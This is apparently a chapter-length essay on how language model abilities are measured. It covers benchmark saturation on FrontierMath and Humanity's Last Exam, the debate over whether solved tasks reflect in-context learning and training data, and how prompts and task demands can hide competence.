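As models did well on more of the older tests, researchers wrote harder ones. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The hardest part of the set, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems, 48 of them private. Epoch AI estimates in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model can reason at length and run code before it submits an answer, which a program then checks.

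When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of the 48 private problems. Later models improved quickly. GPT-5 Pro reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

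Errors in the test caused some of the remaining failures. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI released a new version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4 it corrected twelve problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. If correct solutions to all 19 flawed problems had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original 50. Scores on the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable, and part of the later rise may come from the corrections.

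OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the new version and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. Astra also solved the only remaining Tier 4 problem that no model had solved.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, but the results show no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back.

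*Humanity's Last Exam* covers a wider range of subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected its 2,500 questions from specialists because leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU. They tested each question on leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. This selection partly explains the low early scores, the best of which was 8% in early 2025. Newer models had no part in the selection, so their scores are easier to interpret. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, lists about 25% for Grok 4. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 74.2% for the model of that name, compared with 57.2% to 67.7% for three other recent models.

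Those latest scores are for models with tools, while the models in the original paper answered without them. Tools may account for some of the gain, although Phan and colleagues chose questions that a quick internet search would not answer. Even allowing for this difference and the changes to FrontierMath, models in late 2026 can answer many expert-level questions that models in early 2025 could not.

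### Why beating chance no longer separates leading models

Task solvability would have missed almost all of this progress. Suppose a guess at a Tier 4 answer were right once in 100 times, which is a high estimate because the answers can be large numbers or formulas. Guessing would then get three or more of the 48 problems right only about 1.2% of the time. In July 2025, o4-mini got three right, so by the usual 5% threshold it had already solved Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra, with a near-perfect score, would be put in the same category.

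Humanity's Last Exam gives a similar result. About a quarter of its text-only questions are multiple-choice, according to *ReThinker*, and the rest need an exact short answer. If those multiple-choice questions had five options and the whole exam had the same mix, guessing would score about 5%. With 2,500 questions, a score of 8% is well above that. A measure that counts the exam as solved at 8% doesn't change when the score rises to 74.2%.

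On older tests, even the average score is no longer useful. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that specialists get about 65% right, and non-specialists with web access about 34%. A score of about 31% is enough to distinguish a model from guessing. The six models in OpenAI's comparison score between 92.6% and 96.0%, so they all pass that threshold by more than 60 points. The gap between the best and the worst is about seven questions, which could be luck.

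Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. A count of solved tasks saturates much earlier than an average score, because a task counts as solved once a model passes the chance threshold, even if the model still gets most of the questions wrong. The count is still useful for comparing small models and for tests where leading models are close to guessing, as most were on TASTE.

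Developers now mostly report their models' percentage scores on difficult tests next to those of rival models. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements don't show what random guessing would score. Other organisations combine tests into one number and replace those that saturate. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had removed MMLU-Pro and two other well-known benchmarks from its index. In a later revision, in September 2026, the company also dropped GPQA Diamond, calling the benchmark saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also puts many benchmarks on a single scale, so people can compare models over time.

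Researchers still count the individual problems a model solves. GPT-5 Pro solved six FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but the sets differed, so Epoch AI counted eight solved in total. This is a version of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Epoch AI pooled many more runs in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* to estimate the best that models could do. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs.

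The number of tasks a model solves is easiest to interpret when the model can't succeed by guessing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to produce a proof or disproof that a computer can check, within a budget of $300 per problem. In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and four other models solved none.

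## The view that solved tasks reflect examples and training data

Many results that made large models look capable came from prompts that included worked examples. Lu and colleagues argue that such results are weak evidence of a model's own abilities, because the examples teach it the task. They also argue that instruction-tuned models, which can do many tasks without examples, succeed in much the same way as a base model given examples. Two later papers extend the argument and trace what models can do back to their training data. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, is an author of all three papers, so they are not independent.

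### Why examples might count as training

It is unsurprising that a model does well on a task after developers have trained it on thousands of examples. In an online summary of their paper, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues imagine a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It does this very well but would probably fail at other tasks that need logic, so its success is not evidence of a general ability to reason. They think the case of a model that has just read five worked examples in its prompt is similar. Some research supports the comparison. On simple problems such as fitting a line to data, models seem to process examples in a way that amounts to gradient descent, the method of small corrections that developers use to train weights. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also cite work that found evidence against this.

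Lu and colleagues argue that examples raise scores, whatever the mechanism, so a test of what a model can do by itself has to leave them out. They add that the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list appear at about the size where models become good at using examples. A large model's sudden success on a few-shot test could therefore come from a new ability at the task or from better use of the examples.

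But the mechanism affects what a few-shot success shows. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the examples are evidence about what the model should do. On this account, examples mostly help the model identify a task it can already perform. Similarly, someone who sees a few English words paired with their French equivalents and then gives "fromage" for "cheese" already knew the French word, and needed the examples only to recognize that the task was translation.

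Experiments with altered labels suggest that both accounts are partly right. Models can sort texts correctly even when the examples in the prompt swap the usual labels or replace them with unrelated words. They have to learn from the prompt which label goes with which kind of text, because they couldn't have learned these pairings from their training data. But they must already be able to tell a positive film review from a negative one, because a handful of examples can't teach that.

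### What base GPT-3 could do without examples

Lu and colleagues tested 20 models from four families (GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA), with 60 million to 175 billion parameters. Their 22 tasks were 14 from BIG-Bench that earlier researchers had called emergent in GPT-3, seven picked at random from the rest of BIG-Bench, and GSM8K. They tested the 13 GPT and T5 models on all 22 tasks and the seven Falcon and LLaMA models on four of them. Each prompt contained either no examples or five. To check that their set-up could detect emergent abilities, they gave examples to instruction-tuned models and reproduced the earlier findings of emergence.

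In the main result, base GPT-3 with no examples in the prompt scored above the random baseline on 13 tasks, but on nine of these its score was predictable from those of smaller GPT models. The remaining four tasks met the definition of emergence. On two of them, Misconceptions and Strategy QA, GPT-3 was less than five points above the baseline. The other two were Hindu knowledge and a grammar task with invented words, in which the model must, for example, find the verb in "The grilshaws bolheavened whincely".

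Lu and colleagues then asked whether these two tasks require reasoning. They read 50 questions from each task and judged that a model could answer all 50 of the Hindu knowledge questions by recalling its training data. They classed the grammar task as a test of formal linguistic ability, meaning knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. They considered that only functional abilities, such as reasoning and social understanding, could be dangerous, and they found none that were emergent in base GPT-3.

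This finding is more about whether abilities appear unpredictably than about what the models can do. A task is not emergent if scores on it rise steadily with model size, however well the largest model does, and this ruled out nine of the 13 tasks. For six of those nine, the researchers judged that recall could answer at most four of the 50 questions they read. Base GPT-3, given no examples, therefore beat the listed baseline on six tasks where memory alone would not explain its scores.

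Scoring problems weaken most of these six results. On the hand-marked samples, only Commonsense QA was significantly above chance. One of its questions asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the answer is "populated areas". A model might get that right by associating "people" with "populated". Even so, base GPT-3 solved at least this one task without examples and, apparently, without looking up a stored fact.

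The list of emergent tasks also depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked for answer letters instead of full answers, Hindu knowledge and the grammar task were no longer above the baseline, and the one notable unpredictable gain was on Physical intuition. Lu and colleagues attribute this gain to memory as well, since the questions include one about the type of chemical bond in sodium chloride.

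### Implicit in-context learning

Instruction-tuned models are harder to explain on this view because they do well on many tasks with no examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues propose that instruction tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into something that works like a set of examples. They call this implicit in-context learning. In an illustration they describe as naive, a user asks a chatbot to multiply 920,214 by 2,939, and the model behaves as if the prompt had listed several other multiplications with their answers and ended with this one unanswered. They don't claim that the model literally writes such a list, and they leave the mechanism to later research.

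To test the idea, they used the comparison between GPT-J with examples and Flan-T5-large without them, expecting a large overlap if both models relied on the same mechanism. They left out Modified arithmetic, which a model can't do without examples, and found that the models differed markedly on five of the other 21 tasks. GPT-J did better on Hindu knowledge and, by a small margin, on Analytic entailment, while Flan-T5-large did better on Codenames and Logical deduction. The fifth task was Implicatures, on which GPT-J scored 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

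Two unrelated models would agree on some tasks by chance. If one solves a share a of the tasks and the other a share b, they agree on a given task with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which is the chance that both solve it plus the chance that both fail. Lu and colleagues plot the models' scores without stating how many tasks each solves, but the five differences limit the possibilities. They split three to two, so if the models have x solved tasks in common, one solves x + 3 in total and the other x + 2. The table shows what chance would produce for several values of x. The last column assumes that each model's total is fixed and that luck decides which tasks it solves.

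| Solved by both | Solved by neither | Agreement expected by chance | Probability of agreeing on at least 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 10.5 of 21 | 2% |
| 10 | 6 | 10.9 of 21 | 3% |
| 12 | 4 | 12.0 of 21 | 6% |
| 14 | 2 | 13.9 of 21 | 23% |

The observed agreement is higher than chance in every row, but it is convincing only if both models failed a good number of the same tasks. The formula also treats all tasks as equally hard. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of solving each of 11 easy tasks and a 20% chance of solving each of the other 10. Two models with nothing else in common would then agree on about 16 of the 21 tasks, which is what Lu and colleagues found.

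The same caution applies to Lu and colleagues' second comparison, in which Flan-T5-large agreed with two instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 on 16 of 22 tasks. Chance agreement would be about 11 tasks if each model solved 13, and between 15 and 16 if each solved 18. The researchers took the result as a sign that size has little effect on which tasks a tuned model can solve, though a count of solved tasks can't show how much better the larger models did on them.

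A larger problem is that we would also expect the overlap if both models had the abilities being tested. Two people who learned arithmetic at different schools tend to pass the same arithmetic tests. GPT-J and Flan-T5-large could each have learned to do a task during pretraining (the initial training on text), with examples prompting GPT-J to do it and instructions prompting Flan-T5-large. The overlap does count against the idea that instruction tuning creates abilities that base models lack, but it doesn't show that neither model can reason.

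Lu and colleagues chose Flan-T5-large partly because adding examples to its prompts did not change its performance, which they took to mean that it was too small for in-context learning. But if a model is too small to learn from examples in its prompt, it is not obvious how it could use in-context learning implicitly. Perhaps instruction tuning makes the mechanism easier to use, or perhaps the instructions had already given the model everything the examples would have added, but the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

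Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for a shared mechanism inside the models. They presented simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, through either examples or an instruction. For each method, they copied each attention head's usual output on the task into a run with an uninformative prompt and measured how much more likely this made the right answer. They then added up the outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effect to get a "function vector". When they added this vector to a model's internal activity, the model tended to perform the task even though nothing in the prompt explained it. In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

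If instructions worked by triggering in-context learning, examples and instructions should rely on mostly the same attention heads. They shared seven of the top 20 heads in two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and four in two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. This is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Still, most of the important heads differed, and Davidson and colleagues conclude that examples and instructions use partly overlapping mechanisms. This fits a weak version of implicit in-context learning better than a strong one. The researchers also found that vectors from instruction-tuned models could steer base models, which suggests that the base models already had much of what the tasks required.

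Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should look for the internal mechanisms behind abilities instead of relying on benchmark scores. They would check whether a simple mechanism accompanies an ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the model's behaviour, and whether the mechanism explains the behaviour without referring to individual weights. They say researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities on Jason Wei's list in this way.

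Lu and colleagues support their theory with familiar failures of language models, which make up facts, respond differently when a prompt is slightly reworded, and sometimes reach a right answer through contradictory steps. They argue that a model with real reasoning abilities would not do these things, whereas a model that needs suitable examples, explicit or implicit, would. This standard seems too strict, because people who can reason also misremember facts, misread questions and explain correct answers poorly. Such failures show that a model is unreliable, but an unreliable model may still have some ability to reason.

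### Ninety instruction-tuned models

The many differences between GPT-J and Flan-T5-large make it hard to isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Bigoulaeva and colleagues avoided this problem by doing their own tuning on base models, so that the tuned and untuned versions had the same pretraining. They tuned 90 models from LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, each on 20,000 examples. In the main experiments, these examples came from 37 of the datasets used in FLAN. The researchers compared five settings.

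| Setting | Model | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|---|
| Base Direct | Base | The question only |
| Gold Pipeline | Base | The question and real examples of the task |
| FLAN Direct | Tuned in the ordinary way | The question only |
| SampleGen Direct | Tuned to write its own examples and then an answer | The question only |
| SampleGen Pipeline | Base | The question and examples written by SampleGen |

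SampleGen tests whether a tuned model understands a new task well enough to produce examples of it. The model's final answer might not depend on those examples, so the researchers also gave them to the base model.

They measured similarity between settings with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the tasks by score in each setting and compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They report significant correlations between tuned models and base models given examples for all three models they used. For LLaMA-2 13B, the correlation between Gold Pipeline and FLAN Direct is about 0.68, based on average scores on the 21 tasks.

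Part of such a correlation could come from guessing, because two systems that only guess would both score about 50% on two-option tasks and 14% on seven-option tasks, and so would rank the tasks similarly. Correcting for chance makes little difference here, though. On the 14 tasks with listed options, the chance-corrected scores have a correlation of about 0.64 or 0.73, depending on the baseline for Strange Stories. Most of the tasks on which the tuned model did well were ones on which the base model did well with examples.

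Results were closest on the BIG-Bench tasks and GSM8K, which were unlike anything in the tuning data. The table gives percentage scores for LLaMA-2 13B.

| Task | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | FLAN-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | 33.3 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Strange Stories | 25 or 50 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
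| Tracking shuffled objects | 14.3 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| Causal judgement | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| GSM8K | unclear | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |

On each of these tasks, the base model with examples scored slightly higher than the tuned model without them. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models can solve only tasks that base models can solve through in-context learning. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) similarly found that instruction tuning did not improve a model's knowledge or skills, and that a common form of it that needs fewer computing resources mainly taught models how to begin a response and what style to use.

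Some of Bigoulaeva and colleagues' other results fit this view less well. On QNLI, where the model must judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the tuned 13B model averaged 61.7% and the base model with examples 51.3%. The test seems to have about 2,500 questions, so a score of about 51.7% would be significantly above chance. By that standard, only the tuned model solved the task. On MNLI both versions beat the 33.3% baseline, so task solvability doesn't distinguish them, although the tuned one scored 73.9% and the base one 41.5%.

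The tuning data included other tasks of the same type, which could explain both gaps. But when the researchers tuned a version of the 13B model on a mixture with no tasks of this type, it still scored 66.3% on QNLI and 51.2% on MNLI. Instruction tuning had improved the model on an unfamiliar type of task much more than examples had improved the base model. Tuning on reading tests may have helped with QNLI, which was built from the reading test SQuAD. The base model may also have made poor use of the examples in its prompt, in which case its score with examples underestimates what it had learned in pretraining.

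Bigoulaeva and colleagues also rewrote the Social IQA prompt in six increasingly convoluted ways, reasoning that tuned and base models should get worse in a similar way if they work alike. The first rewriting lowered the score of the base model with examples from 63.7% to 52.3%, while the FLAN-tuned model stayed at about 62%. By the sixth, the base model had fallen to 48.0% and the FLAN-tuned model to 52.8%. SampleGen fell furthest, from 62.2% to 40.0%. With a prompt in Scottish Gaelic, every model scored about a third, which is chance, perhaps only because none of them handled Gaelic well enough to follow the task.

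In a smaller set of experiments on inference tasks alone, the correlation between SampleGen's own answers and those of the base model using SampleGen's examples was 0.357, which is not significant. Two other comparisons in that set gave significant correlations of 0.776 and 0.713. The researchers also expected a tuned model to do better on tasks that more closely resembled its tuning data. The scores followed this pattern, but not significantly. The researchers attribute both nonsignificant results to the small number of tasks.

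The paper's broadest conclusion is that pretraining data limits what tuned models can solve. The argument is that base models depend on patterns in their pretraining data, and that tuned models must have the same limits because their scores correlate with those of base models. But a correlation in scores doesn't establish a common limit. Pupils' marks before and after a course usually correlate, even if the course taught all of them something new. The experiments also used models with at most 13 billion parameters and fairly light tuning. The results are good evidence that 20,000 instruction examples add few new abilities to such models, but much weaker evidence about the longer training that developers now use, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

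### Context-directed extrapolation

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi combine these findings into a general account in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2026, revised October 2026). They argue that a language model solves a task by extending patterns from its training data, and that the prompt determines which patterns the model uses. They call this context-directed extrapolation. Examples in the prompt provide the direction in a base model, while an instruction is enough in an instruction-tuned model.

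They reject the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only string together likely words. One of their counterexamples is the invented phrase "winking at pringles", which can't have been in the models' training data. Given a single explanation that it means indulging in frivolity, models could interpret it in new sentences. In another counterexample, the base version of Llama 3 70B was given two sums whose answers were one too high, and then answered 8 + 3 with 12.

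Bonial and colleagues also reject the idea that models have advanced reasoning like that of people. They describe reasoning using three levels from a scheme that educators use to classify learning. The first is remembering, or retrieving knowledge. The second is understanding, which means grasping material well enough to explain it, give examples and classify familiar cases, as a pupil does who has learned what a verb is and can pick out familiar ones. The third is applying, which they define as solving a new kind of problem by working out which knowledge is relevant, as a linguist does when identifying the verbs in an unknown language. They argue that language models reach the second level but not the third. When a prompt contains worked examples, they say, the person who chose the examples has already worked out which knowledge is relevant.

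Proponents of this view cite tests in which models did much worse after researchers changed a familiar task so that the usual answer was wrong. They also cite a test of spotting social blunders, such as a guest telling a host that he dislikes apple pie just before the host serves one. Children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82 on average, and the best models scored 0.4. Those models were versions of Flan-T5 tested in 2023, so their scores are poor evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

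Bonial and colleagues derive two predictions from their account. The first is that a model's scores on tests of application should vary widely when its training data contains little that is relevant. The second is that changes to a prompt that preserve the task's meaning will affect results more than changes that preserve its surface form but disrupt the cue that selects the right patterns. The second prediction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, in which those cues should matter most, so the wording may be reversed. The researchers say existing results support both predictions, but they rely on the same cases they use to argue for the account. Predictions made before seeing the results would provide a stronger test.

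They also say their account would be "incomplete" if a model kept succeeding at the level of application after hostile changes to the prompt had ruled out any help from training data. This test is useful but hard to apply, because developers rarely disclose all their training data and almost any success could come from extending some pattern in it. Without a limit on how far a model can extend a pattern, extrapolation and reasoning are hard to tell apart.

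The account covers only text-only language models. Bonial and colleagues exclude agents, models with tools and systems that combine language models with other programs, because extra memory, feedback and computation can change what a model can do. Many of the strongest results of 2026 therefore fall outside the account, including those on FrontierMath, where models can run code. The account may still help explain why a text-only model's success can depend so heavily on its prompt.

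The view's claim about base models is stronger than the evidence. Bonial and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues when they write that base models can't solve benchmark tasks unless the prompt contains examples. But in Lu and colleagues' table, base GPT-3 beat the baseline on 13 of 22 tasks without examples. Defenders of the view could answer that most of those tasks need only recall or knowledge of language, and that many of the margins disappear under stricter scoring. That answer doesn't account for Commonsense QA. More recent base models also score far above chance on MMLU without examples, although much of MMLU tests recall.

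Logical deduction, which Bonial and colleagues use as their illustration, gives the view mixed support. Examples raised the base LLaMA-2 13B model's score from chance, which is 20%, to 28.7%, but it still got most of the questions wrong. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the tuned Flan-T5-large did markedly better than chance on this task without examples, while GPT-J with examples did not.

### Safety conclusions and the forecast about scale

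Lu and colleagues present their results as an answer to the worry that dangerous abilities could appear without warning. If models' successes come from memory, language skills and in-context learning, users control what the models do. The University of Bath (2024) went further in a press release, calling language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful, saying that the results do not mean AI is no threat at all, and that the evidence does not support the emergence of the complex thinking skills linked to particular threats. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi (2025) advised policymakers to concentrate on existing problems such as fake news.

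A critic drew the opposite conclusion in an online discussion of the paper's 2023 preprint. If abilities depend on prompts, the critic argued, people who experiment with prompts may get much stronger abilities out of existing models, and progress could be faster than expected. One author replied that the team had addressed a different worry, whether models plan and reason beyond what their prompts require, and had found no evidence that they do.

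The reply answers only one concern. A model that acts only on instructions is still dangerous if someone tells it to do harm and it can. GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" cybersecurity rating reflects what it can do when asked. An instruction may also specify little of the work. On Epoch AI's unsolved mathematical problems, for example, a model has to work out the proof itself. The 22 tasks were also a narrow basis for a conclusion about dangerous abilities, since none tested hacking, deception or long-term planning.

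Lu and colleagues found that Flan-T5-large and the much larger GPT-3 models solve mostly the same tasks, and they predicted that "further scaling will probably not alter this trend". Read narrowly, this prediction is only about size, and later models aren't a clean test of it because developers have changed much more than size.

The press release made the broader forecast that larger models would follow detailed prompts better but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". That forecast has held up poorly by any ordinary measure of what models can do. Lu and colleagues had included GSM8K because even the latest models struggled with its grade-school problems. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier and two problems that no mathematician had solved. Someone who accepts context-directed extrapolation can still say that such models extend patterns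 from their training, or that the account doesn't cover results obtained with tools. That would preserve the explanation, but the explanation would no longer support the forecast, because extrapolation would then be enough for tasks that the press release implied were out of reach.

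## The view that tests miss what models can do

Lu and colleagues worry about crediting a model with an ability it lacks. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a low score that a model can't do a task, when another prompt or another way of reading its answers would show that it can. Measuring task solvability makes this mistake more likely because the prompt can't include examples that could show the model what to do.

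### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying capacity. Noam Chomsky made the distinction central to linguistics in 1965, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that fair comparisons between people and machines also depend on it. A student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic.

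Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that psychologists who study people consider whether either success or failure on a test could be misleading about ability, but that researchers who study language models question successes and mostly take failures at face value. They suspect that this imbalance comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as human, but they don't think one bias can correct another.

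One example involves sentences with nested clauses, where a verb must agree with a noun many words earlier. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled these better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

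Some researchers doubt that "competence" means anything for a model. The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a language model's behaviour is its competence. A person who loses track of a sentence can recover with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities from the same text every time, so Katzir thinks more time would not help it. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition does not rely on human-like knowledge, but it leaves open which conditions are ideal. If they included unlimited further training, almost any large network would be competent at almost anything. A claim about a model's competence is therefore unclear unless it specifies what help the model may have.

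### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher can read these probabilities directly or ask the model which word is likely to come next. Asking is a harder test, because the model must predict the right word and also report it.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared asking a model questions with reading its probabilities directly, using three Flan-T5 models and three models from the GPT-3 family. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose a plausible ending (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), and tell the grammatical "Every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "Every child have studied". Hu and Levy tested three kinds of question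 for each task. Reading the probabilities directly gave the best results except in a few cases on the first two tasks. The two methods also agreed less as the questions moved further from plain word prediction. Models did better on grammar when a question showed both sentences than when it showed one at a time.

Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer questions about grammar is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammar. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns as its competence and its replies as its performance. This gives Katzir's opponents a way to measure competence, but mainly for knowledge of language. No pair of probabilities corresponds to the ability to plan a journey or prove a theorem. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which companies may not give. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped letting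 researchers obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models.

### Why task demands matter most for small models

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required speech would miss this understanding. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. They differ from the difficulty of the skill being tested. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while presenting the sums as word problems adds the need to read.

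Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether these demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones. They gave 13 base models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, a more demanding and a less demanding form of each test. For digit patterns and trick questions, the model wrote the answer in the more demanding form and chose from listed answers in the other. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. For word prediction and grammar, Hu and Frank asked the model in the more demanding form and read its probabilities in the other.

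On the three tests scored by accuracy, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two forms in log odds:

gap = log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))

where a is the accuracy on the less demanding form and b the accuracy on the other. Scores of 80% and 60% give a gap of about 0.98, and scores of 90% and 85% give about 0.46. The gap tended to shrink as models grew, significantly so on every test except the trick questions. The Pythia models were an exception, with a fairly flat gap on several tests. Hu and Frank also tested ten saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, from different points in its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, the less demanding form showed good performance earlier.

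Guessing could affect the results for the digit patterns and the trick questions. A model that knows nothing will choose the right one of two answers half the time but will almost never write it, so it shows a large gap between the two methods with no hidden ability behind it. That gap shrinks when the model learns to do the task at all. Guessing doesn't affect the results for grammar, where chance is 50% for both methods, or word prediction, where the researchers compared the probability of the right word. Those two tests are therefore better evidence that task demands hide what small models have learned.

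On the grammar test, Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance when asked which sentence was better, but generally scored higher when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. The same model could therefore fail the task by one method and solve it by the other. Hu and Frank conclude that the size at which an ability appears depends partly on the test. When larger models solve more tasks, some of the increase may come from better handling of prompts and answer formats rather than new knowledge of the subject.

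### Abilities that appear before ordinary prompts reveal them

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for abilities that a model has acquired but does not yet show. They studied image-generating models rather than language models because they could control all the training data. In one experiment, they trained a model on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for a small blue circle, which was not in the training data.

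With ordinary prompts, some of five training runs produced small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on saved copies of the models. They either exaggerated the colour in the prompt or changed the model's internal activity by adding and subtracting the components that represented each property. Both worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. Neither worked much earlier, which suggests that the model first had to learn to vary size and colour separately, and that the interventions did not produce the circles by themselves.

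Park and colleagues found something similar with photographs of celebrities. A model that had to combine "female" with "wearing a hat" could not do so from ordinary prompts at any point in 2 million training steps, but did when the researchers changed its internal activity. They propose that generative models in general acquire abilities before ordinary prompts can bring them out. Their experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in language models, whose abilities are much harder to separate into parts such as size and colour.

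### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that adding a single sentence to a prompt can greatly improve a model's score. They put "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its working, and then used a second prompt to ask for the final answer. This raised the score of a version of InstructGPT from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Giving the model eight example questions with answers but no working raised its MultiArith score to only 33.8%.

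Adding the sentence to a zero-shot prompt can also change whether a task counts as solved. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra questions with five options each, it raised the score from 22.4% to 33.5%. The percentages fit a test of 254 questions, on which guessing would score at least 22.4% nearly a fifth of the time, but at least 33.5% less than once in a million attempts.

Scores on MultiArith depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Of the 16 phrases that Kojima and colleagues tried, "Let's think" gave 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. Asking for reasoning did not always help. It lowered the score on a test of common sense from 68.8% to 64.6%, and small models gained little from it on arithmetic.

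One explanation is that a model answering immediately can do only a limited amount of computation. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models with the standard design can't solve many multi-step problems when they answer immediately. Writing intermediate steps gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep partial results, much as pen and paper help a person with long division. This also weakens Katzir's argument that extra time doesn't help a model.

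A model can do the extra computation without producing words. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. One test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With the same prompt, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

Developers now train reasoning models to write out their working without being asked, so a model taking a zero-shot test in 2026 often has help that GPT-3 did not have. The amount of reasoning allowed is one of the test conditions for these models, so a failure with a small allowance is weak evidence about what the model could do with a larger one.

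### How much wording still matters

For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023), Sun, Shaib and Wallace collected 319 instructions written by graduate students for tasks in two large benchmarks. For all five models they list, average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points lower with these unfamiliar instructions than with instructions the models had seen during tuning. In another test, on seven datasets, a familiar instruction for the wrong task worked better on average than an unfamiliar one for the right task.

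Layout can matter more than wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites earlier work in which changes to spacing, capitals and separators moved scores by up to 76 points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples shifted scores by 30 points.

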